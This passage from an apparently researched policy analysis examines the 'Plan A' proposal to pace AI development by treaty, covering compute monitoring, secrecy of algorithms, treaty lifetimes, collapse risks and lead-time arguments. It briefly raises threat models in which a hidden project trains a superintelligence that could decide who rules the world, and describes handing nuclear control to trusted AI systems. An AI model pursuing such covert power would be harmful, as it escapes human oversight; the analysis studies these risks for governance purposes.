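| MIRI's treaty | Chips, and people who could do banned research | Shrinks at a rate that depends on how well the ban works |
| Restricted compute | Chips and factories | Keeps its size in compute if the ceiling rises with algorithms, otherwise shrinks |
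| Plan S | Chips, researchers and their funding | Shrinks very slowly if the taboo holds |

The proposals that slow the shrinkage most would replace much of the search for small sites with surveillance of AI researchers. There are far fewer researchers than computers, so this would probably be cheaper. Whether it would intrude less depends on how many people governments had to treat as possible researchers.

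### Publication and the cheap algorithm

The most worrying possibility for Plan A is that researchers will find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The plan would then have spread the algorithm to every hidden site in the world, and no government could take it back.

The critic who raised it proposed nearly the opposite of Plan A's openness. Only people with security clearances would be allowed to learn advanced methods, and spreading them would be a serious crime. The United States and China would each station officials permanently in the other's laboratories to see what the researchers there were doing.

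Another participant asked what would happen under those rules after the discovery. Both governments would have the algorithm, and each could run it on a few hidden machines. The agreement would then survive only if each government feared the system too much to use it, even while suspecting that the other was already using it. A Plan A co-author endorsed these comments and added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible.

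The reply shows that secrecy could not save the agreement once somebody had found the algorithm, but it does not refute the critic's main claim that secrecy would delay the discovery. The critic accepted that the algorithm would probably be fatal even if only the two governments had it, but still wanted the extra years before it was discovered.

The choice depends on how such a discovery would be made. Openness would do little harm if the discovery required large experiments, because inspectors could anticipate them and regulators could stop them. But if a small group could make the discovery with theory and toy models, every published paper would help the search. In either case, chip monitoring could not contain the discovery once it was made.

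### The case for an end date

Plan A isn't meant to monitor small hardware forever. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the view behind the plan, which is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. *Introducing Plan A* argues for using the agreement within a decade or two because treaties lapse, any covert project keeps advancing, and dangerous training may eventually fit on a university laboratory's hardware. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

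Finishing would mean building AI systems that governments could trust with the most dangerous decisions. Alexander describes a handover in about 2040. People would still set policy after that, but a trusted AI system would control the nuclear weapons and refuse to launch them in a coup. Broken treaties and secret projects would then matter much less. The trusted systems could wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if they needed the time.

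Even after the handover, somebody in 2050 could train a harmful system at a small site with cheap hardware, and the trusted systems would have to defend against it or do the monitoring themselves. The end date therefore limits how long people must keep up the monitoring, if the handover succeeds.

The length of the stop before the handover matters a great deal. The scenario allows about five years, but Alexander also writes of spending about ten at that level. Suppose that when the ceiling stops, a 90-day run that reaches it takes 3.2 million H100-equivalents, 100 times the number in the earlier example. That number would then fall as follows:

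| Improvement in algorithms per year | H100-equivalents needed after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 305,000 | 29,000 |
| 2× | 100,000 | 3,100 |
| 3× | 13,000 | 54 |

A five-year stop looks manageable even at 3× a year, because the site would still be slightly above today's detection floor for undisguised sites. After ten years at 3×, the hardware needed would fit in a small room. Relying on an end date therefore also requires slower algorithmic progress, or luck. Safety research might also take longer than planned, in which case Alexander says the AI Futures Project would recommend going slower. That is sensible for safety but would give sites more time to shrink.

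### How long treaties last

To support his first reason, Alexander says that the START and New START treaties between the United States and Russia held for "a good few decades", and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

The first example is roughly right. START was in force from 1994 to 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 for ten years, and the US and Russian presidents extended it by five years in 2021. The Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026) records that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and rejected inspections and data exchanges. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) notes. It lasted 15 years, but Russia openly stopped cooperating with verification after only 12.

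The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026) carried an Axios report that the two governments were close to agreeing to observe the limits after expiry, although the draft still needed approval. But the Belfer Center's chronology ends with the United States saying that restraint between two countries was no longer possible.

The Iran deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States left in May 2018, so "two years" fairly describes American participation. The other parties stayed, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The deal was a political commitment that the US Senate never ratified, so a new president could easily abandon it. The same would be true of a pacing agreement in that form.

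Other agreements have lasted much longer:

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Since 1961 | Still in force |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Still in force, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 to 2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons program |
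| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988 to 2019 | The United States withdrew |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Still in force, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

The INF Treaty collapsed over compliance disputes, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Deep Cuts Fact Sheet After New START*. But a series of treaties can last longer than any one treaty in it. According to Bortnik's *The Potential Extension of New START*, New START was the last of seven treaties since 1972 that limited American and Soviet or Russian strategic weapons. New treaties replaced old ones as they expired, so some form of limit existed for much of five decades.

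These examples suggest that fifty years of restraint is possible, but we can't safely assume it. The longest-lived treaties either forbid something few governments badly want, as in Antarctica, or can survive some cheating, as the chemical weapons ban can survive a few hidden shells. A pacing agreement might not survive cheating, because a secret superintelligence might decide who rules the world. The closest comparison is with the bilateral missile treaties, under which two rivals inspected each other's most important weapons. Those treaties lasted between 15 and 31 years.

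If an agreement has a constant 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 67% chance of lasting twenty. At 5% a year, the chances fall to 60% and 36%. The AI Futures Project lists the failure rate of such deals as a subject that needs more research, and notes that Plan A would be a much bigger deal than its predecessors.

#### What a collapse would leave behind

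The danger of a lapse depends on how much compute governments accumulated while the agreement lasted. Davidson calls Plan A's growing stock of compute "dry tinder". By his reading of the plan, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

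Plan A's defense is the threat of mutually assured compute destruction. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, each within easy reach of the other country. Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. By 2040, doing so would mean destroying chip factories and robots as well as data centers, and so most of the physical economy. The side that cheated might also have already copied its best models elsewhere.

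*Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may not be the main source of risk. If researchers spend the years of the agreement learning to make AI safe, a fast intelligence explosion in 2040 could be less dangerous than a slower one in 2030. This argument depends on how much they learn. It also suggests that an early failure of the agreement, such as one in 2033, would be especially bad, since compute would have grown a lot by then and safety research would have had little time.

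### Who gets there first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave a reason to worry less about small developers. Better chips and algorithms let more people reach a given capability (the access effect), but they also make the largest developers' systems more capable (the performance effect). Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first. They can discover the dangers and warn others, and governments can prepare defenses before the capabilities become common.

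The earlier table shows how long the warning might be. If a large developer has 32,000 H100-equivalents, a small one has 1,000, and neither adds more, the large one leads by about three years at the recent speed of algorithmic progress and about six years at half that speed. Slowing algorithmic progress therefore lengthens the warning as well as delaying the danger. The lead would be shorter if the small developer added chips. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

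Lead time helps most when defenders can use the new capability to fix the weakness an attacker would exploit. For example, if a leading model finds flaws in common software, engineers can repair many of them before criminals have a model that good. Plan A could make this preparation easier by spreading capable systems widely. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast for 2035 is about ten companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

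But a fixed ceiling weakens the argument. Licensed developers stop at the ceiling, while a hidden project can continue past it. The project would then reach the next capability before anyone had seen it in a supervised laboratory. While the ceiling is rising, the largest developers keep their lead, so the warning is least reliable in the years when the smallest dangerous site shrinks fastest.

A lead also doesn't help much against attacks that need to succeed only once to cause irreversible harm, such as the release of an engineered pathogen for which no vaccine is ready. One critic of Plan A cited a forecast that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence after the discovery of a much more efficient kind of algorithm. If 10,000 groups each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that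 year would be 63%. Defenses that stopped 90% of the attempts would reduce it to about 10%, which is still too high to accept every year.
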